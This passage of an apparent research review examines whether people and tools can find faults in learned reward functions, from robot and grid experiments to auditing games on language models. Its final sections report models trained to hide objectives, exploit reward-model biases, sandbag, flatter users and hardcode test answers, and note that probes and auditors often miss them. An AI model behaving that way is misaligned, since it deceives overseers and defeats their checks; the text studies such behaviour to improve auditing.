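The coefficient scores the whole reward, so it is little help in finding missing features. For the same reason, rotated features get the same coefficient as distance and tilt. A value of 0.4 could mean that a weight is wrong, that a feature is missing or that a feature measures something other than what it is named for. If no choice of weights gets the coefficient above 0.8, it is reasonable to suspect a missing feature, but inconsistent preferences would have the same effect. In the Lunar Lander study, the researchers assumed that the eight features were sufficient.

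### Whether better-scoring features led to better rewards

None of these studies varied a score such as DCI, the mutual information gap or the fidelity of descriptions and then measured whether people specified better rewards. Most couldn't have done so, because their features were hand-written or existed only as phrases in a conversation.

The comparison of expert-taught and user-taught features by Bobu and colleagues comes closest to testing this. The set with the lower error against the true features gave better rewards when the robot started from nothing. But in both cases a program computed the weights from expert data, so we can learn little from this result about features whose weights a person has to set by hand.

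The Lunar Lander study could test this with a small change. One group would get the eight original features, and the other would get eight mixtures of them from which the originals could be recovered exactly. Both groups could then express the same rewards, so any difference in how well the trained agents landed would come from the features. The test would need more people than the original study, in which success rates had a standard deviation of about 45 percentage points across participants. With that much variation, each group would need about 50 practitioners for an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point difference.

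## Whether people can find faults in a learned reward

In an audit, the user first works out what the reward encourages and then notices that this isn't what they wanted. Suppose the robot with the cup has learned the reward 2a + t, which encourages tilting. A user who can report that both weights are positive and that distance counts twice as much as tilt understands this reward perfectly, but will miss the fault unless they also realize that tilting the cup could spill the coffee. A user can also detect a fault without understanding the reward. Anyone who sees the robot tip the cup knows that something is wrong, even if they can't say which weight caused it.

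Testing whether people understand a reward is easier than testing whether they can find its faults, because the experimenter can check their answers against the reward itself and doesn't have to plant any faults. The practitioners who picked the better of two rewards, with or without the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, were doing something close to finding faults. The main experiments on explaining rewards to people measured understanding instead.

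### Complexity and distortion

For explanations of rewards, the closest thing to a validated score is distortion, which Sanneman and colleagues measured for their maps of grouped situations along with a second number, complexity:

complexity = I(X; Z) = average of D_KL[P(Z|X) ‖ P(Z)],

distortion = (1/N) Σ (ŷ(z) − y)².

X is the situation and Z is its group. For each of N situations, y is the true reward and ŷ(z) is the best single guess for its group, which is the group's average reward. D_KL measures, in bits, how far one probability distribution is from another. When each situation belongs to exactly one group, complexity is the entropy of the groups, so a map with eight equally common groups has a complexity of 3 bits.

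Suppose the best square of a 5 × 5 grid is in a corner, and the reward falls by 0.25 with every step away from it, from 1 to −1. A map that groups the squares by column has a complexity of 2.32 bits and a distortion of 0.125. A map with five diagonal bands (0–1, 2–3, 4, 5–6 and 7–8 steps from the corner) has a complexity of 2.23 bits and a distortion of 0.012. The two maps look about equally complex, but the second shows nearly the whole reward.

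Sanneman and colleagues generated their maps with the information bottleneck, a method that maximises I(Y; Z) − β·I(X; Z), where Y is the reward. A larger β gives fewer and coarser groups. With this method alone, distortion falls as complexity rises, so an experiment couldn't separate their effects. They therefore also made maps that were good at predicting something irrelevant, such as a square's column. They made 15 maps for each reward, using three such objectives at five levels of complexity.

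In the grid experiment, people planned a path across 25 squares. One reward fell smoothly with distance from the best square, and the other gave each square a random value between −1 and 1. Fifty-one people took part, and the researchers kept 45 after leaving out those who failed attention checks or gave incomplete answers. In the colour experiment, people planned a path that collected coloured samples. A sample's value depended on how blue it was, either smoothly or through eight bins with values set by hand. Forty-seven people took part, and the researchers kept 45. For each reward, a participant saw one map, ranked a set of squares or colours, drew the best path and filled in a standard workload questionnaire.

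| Reward | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best demonstration | Complexity and workload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, smooth | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, eight bins | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

The link between complexity and workload became significant in both experiments when the researchers pooled the two rewards and allowed for some people reporting a high workload whatever the task. Each extra bit of complexity added about 34 points of workload in the grid experiment and 39 in the colour experiment.

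The feature ranking scores are oddly low. The fitted line for the grid gives 0.35 for a map with no distortion, while someone who guessed a strict order would average at least 0.33. Scores on bad maps fell well below 0.33, so ties between squares of the same colour probably counted against people. If so, part of the −0.97 comes from the scoring, because a map that gives many squares the same colour tends to have more distortion and more ties, however well people understand it.

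#### Why behaviour followed distortion in only one experiment

Sanneman and colleagues offer two reasons why distortion did not predict people's paths in the colour experiment. First, some participants found the best path by luck even when their map gave no useful information, which raised scores at high distortion. Second, participants had the extra step of looking up each colour sample on a separate chart before planning a route through a different grid. In the grid experiment, the map lay on the same squares that people had to cross.

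A narrower range of distortion may have contributed. Distortion reached only about 0.10 for the smooth colour reward, compared with 0.20 or more in the grid. The fitted line for colours falls by 1.11 per unit of distortion, so the best and worst maps should differ by only about 0.11 in best demonstration score. The line for the grid falls by 2.19 per unit, so the expected difference there is more than 0.4. The smaller effect is easy to miss with 45 people.

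#### What distortion can do for an auditor

An auditor can compute distortion from the reward function alone, without a list of true factors, which is a large advantage over DCI or the mutual information gap. But distortion is an average, so rare faults barely affect it. Suppose a reward is 2 points too high in 1% of situations and is otherwise constant. A map that hides this fault has a distortion of only 0.04. According to the line fitted to the grid, that would lower people's best demonstration score by about 0.09. The map would count as a good explanation even though nobody could use it to find the fault.

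Both numbers depend only on how the map groups situations, so they stay the same whether its axes are distance and tilt or the two rotated features. Distortion can therefore help to decide how much of a reward to show people, but not which features to use. In the experiments, the features were squares and colours that anyone could see, and the participants never had to say whether a reward was wrong.

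### Kinds of explanation

Sanneman and Shah had earlier compared many ways of explaining a reward in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). Their motive was close to auditing, since the plan for the experiments, *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), argues that a person who sees the gaps in a robot's model of the reward can teach it more efficiently. But the experiments measured how well people understood the reward, rather than whether they could find faults in it.

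Stating the reward directly worked well regardless of how many features it had, but people had a higher workload when they were given all or nearly all of the reward. Abstractions, which group related features together, were the best explanations after direct statements. For complex rewards, abstractions also lowered workload, and people rated them more highly.

When rewards had more features, people had to do more work and understood less. This matters for the reward model built on a sparse autoencoder, whose weights would fill more than 1,300 pages at 50 to a page. The weights would have to be grouped in some way for an auditor to review them, and the grouping could hide a fault.

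People may also need to see more than the reward. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) reports an experiment in which 124 people watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Each person saw heat maps of what the agent was attending to, bars that split its predicted future reward into types, both, or neither. Only the group with both understood the agent significantly better than the group with neither. The bars resemble the terms of a weighted sum, so this is mild evidence against relying on such terms alone. But the experiment tested understanding of the agent, which depends on more than the reward.

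### Heat maps and simplified rewards

Researchers have used inspection tools to find real faults in learned rewards, but they were often testing their own tools on rewards whose correct version they knew. Michaud and colleagues found that a network gave reward when no goal was visible. They also examined rewards learned for two Atari games by blurring one region of the screen at a time and recording how much the predicted reward changed.

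In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the ball's position mattered most to the network. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the score display mattered most, because the network had learned that a change in the displayed score means the player has just earned a point. It couldn't use this shortcut in Breakout, where the display updates one step too late.

This looks like a serious fault, and removing the display did make the Seaquest reward much noisier while leaving the Breakout reward unchanged. The effect on agents was less predictable:

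| Game | Agent's score with the display | Agent's score without it | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seaquest | 712 | 540 | −24% |
| Breakout | 142 | 90 | −37% |

Among the four agents trained on the learned rewards, scores fell more without the display in the game where the heat map had shown no sign of a problem. Agents trained on the true rewards also scored lower without the display, so removing it affected more than the reward.

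Michaud and colleagues explain that heat maps are a poor guide to how a reward affects behaviour because they treat every change in the reward as equally important. Multiplying all rewards by ten changes no behaviour, but swapping the rewards of the best and second-best situations can change a lot. They recommend using heat maps to look for possible faults and hand-made test cases to check them. The study shows that experts can detect faults, but it had no outside participants and doesn't show how many faults the experts would have missed if they hadn't known the correct reward.

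#### Removing harmless complications first

A reward can look strange and still be correct, because potential shaping can change its values without changing the best behaviour. Suppose an agent walks back and forth along a corridor of four squares and should receive 1 each time it steps onto the last one. A learned reward might instead give 10, 10 and 11 for the three steps forward and −10 for every step back. Ignoring discounting, the extra amounts cancel whenever the agent returns to a square, so this is the same task. An auditor who read the numbers would probably conclude that the function mostly rewards walking forward.

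Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, propose simplifying a learned reward before anyone looks at it. Their program searches for the potential shaping that makes the reward as simple as possible.

One measure of simplicity is the average size of the reward. Minimising it favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. In the corridor, this can recover rewards of 0, 0 and 1 for the steps forward and 0 for each step back. The other measure is how much the reward changes from one step to the next, and minimising it favours smooth rewards.

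On 10 × 10 grids, the method recovered something close to the original reward even after the researchers added random shaping. It did worse on learned rewards, the kind auditors have to read. Grid rewards learned from preference comparisons still looked very noisy, and those learned from demonstrations were even further from the true reward. In another task, driving a car up a hill, Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise probably reflects the learned reward's errors accurately. If so, an auditor can see that the reward is flawed, but not necessarily how.

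The researchers judged the results by looking at their own plots, so the study doesn't measure how well other people understand the simplified rewards. Their method also works on a reward's values rather than its features, so it would not turn the rotated cup features back into distance and tilt.

### Stand-ins for the user

Some researchers replace the user with a program so they can test many explanations with little effort. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, explain a reward by showing what an agent did, an alternative from the same starting point, and the average reward of each. In their example, a car that drives straight gets an average reward of 4 and an alternative path gets 2, so a user might guess that the reward penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane.

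Their program searches for good alternatives using six criteria: a large difference in reward, similarity to the original, variety across explanations, an important starting moment, realistic behaviour and shortness. They tested it on one learned reward, for an agent that rescues people from a burning building. They trained a neural network on 800 pairs of original and alternative behaviour, described by 46 hand-written features, and used it to predict the reward of new behaviour.

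The correlation between the network's predictions and the learned reward was at most 0.60, so the explanations conveyed no more than 36% of the reward's variance. The network learned much more from pairs found by searching than from random pairs, and the most useful search criterion was a large difference in reward.

Wehner and colleagues say that this doesn't prove the explanations inform people. Nobody would study 800 pairs, and a person can compare only a few things at once, so brevity probably matters more to people than it did to the network. The test also measures only understanding, so a network that had learned to copy a faulty reward exactly would get a perfect score.

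#### A tester who approves or rejects explanations

The method in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) includes detecting faults in the learned reward. Suppose a self-driving car learns from examples in which the driver stops for people walking dogs, and no dog appears alone. A reward for stopping only when a person and a dog appear together fits these examples, but so does a reward for stopping when either one appears.

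The car's explanation of its reward in a familiar situation lists how much each feature contributes. If dogs have little weight in the list, a tester can see that the car might not stop for a stray one, even though no stray appears in the data. The tester rejects the explanation, receives one based on another reward that fits the data, and says which is closer to the right reasoning. The program then discards the rewards that conflict with this answer and repeats the process.

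For a weighted sum, the contributions are the weights, because the gradient of w·φ with respect to φ is w. A tester who could write down the right weights would therefore give all the contributions in one answer. If the tester only chooses between pairs of random explanations, each choice removes half of the remaining possibilities on average, so seven choices would remove about 99% of them.

A saliency map, as Mahmud and colleagues define it, shows the absolute values of the weights. This hides exactly the fault in the cup example, because 2a − t and 2a + t both appear as 2 and 1. The results for the three tasks in which the car or agent must avoid a hazard show how much the signs matter:

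| Task | No feedback on explanations | Feedback on signed weights | Feedback on absolute weights | Best possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stop for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoid lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |

The numbers are the average true reward of agents in new environments, after 64 choices between explanations. In the dog task, feedback on absolute weights made the result much worse than no feedback. The tester could confirm that dogs were important but could not indicate whether the car should earn or lose reward for stopping. More examples did not solve the original problem, because the accuracy of these weighted sums stopped improving after 128 ranked demonstrations.

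The method is meant for a human tester, but the study reports no participants, and its theory assumes that the tester always ranks explanations correctly. Ranking them correctly is the hard part of an audit, especially if the features are mixtures like the rotated cup features. The results show how useful detecting faults would be for repairing a reward, but not how often people would detect them.

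### Searching language models for planted faults

People have found planted faults in language models, where the auditor has no list of weights to read. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. Its training had taught it to exploit systematic biases in reward models and to conceal this, according to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective.

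This directly tests whether people can detect faults. It shows that skilled auditors can succeed, but since only four teams took part and three succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Four teams are also too few to compare tools, and a team can't play the game again once it knows the answer.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a game with five models, some of which deliberately performed worse than they could under certain conditions. Auditors who could only talk to the models could not reliably identify the underperforming ones. The UK's AI Security Institute says that sparse autoencoders and linear probes were useful but fragile and easily confused, and that they sometimes missed models that were underperforming on purpose. For an auditor, missing a fault is worse than a false alarm because the faulty model goes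 into use.

#### Comparing tools with an AI auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor so that they could compare tools on many more cases. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. The behaviours include flattering the user, cheating on programming tests, and leaving loopholes in the reward functions the model writes. Half of the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that describe it.

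The agent ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
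| Have the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Start many of the model's answers with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Push the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second language model wrote varied inputs for the agent. When the agent had to write its own, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. The five tools that use a model's internal state raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, these tools slightly reduced the agent's average success.

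Features did help in particular cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. With sparse autoencoder features related to regulation and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8, because it could use the features to decide what to ask about. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15.

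Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The agent had a good clue, a feature described as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but it asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The description covered the topic but not the fault. A person reading reward features faces the same problem, since they can understand what a feature is about and still miss the fault.

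While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output was informative about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on these checks didn't always help the agent find the behaviour, a general problem the researchers call a tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. Sometimes the output distracted it, as when the push towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have. Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. A feature score based on descriptions could fail to predict audit results for the same reasons.

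People might make better use of the same features than Haiku 4.5 did. The researchers who found that LMArena voters penalise refusals read the strongest examples before drawing that conclusion. A more capable agent might also do better, so the weak results for sparse autoencoders may not last.

The benchmark also has little penalty for false alarms. Every model has a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses don't lower the score if the tenth is right. Someone auditing a reward has to decide which weights to change, and a false alarm can lead them to break a part that worked. A tool that raises many suspicions could therefore do well on the benchmark and still be of little use to them.
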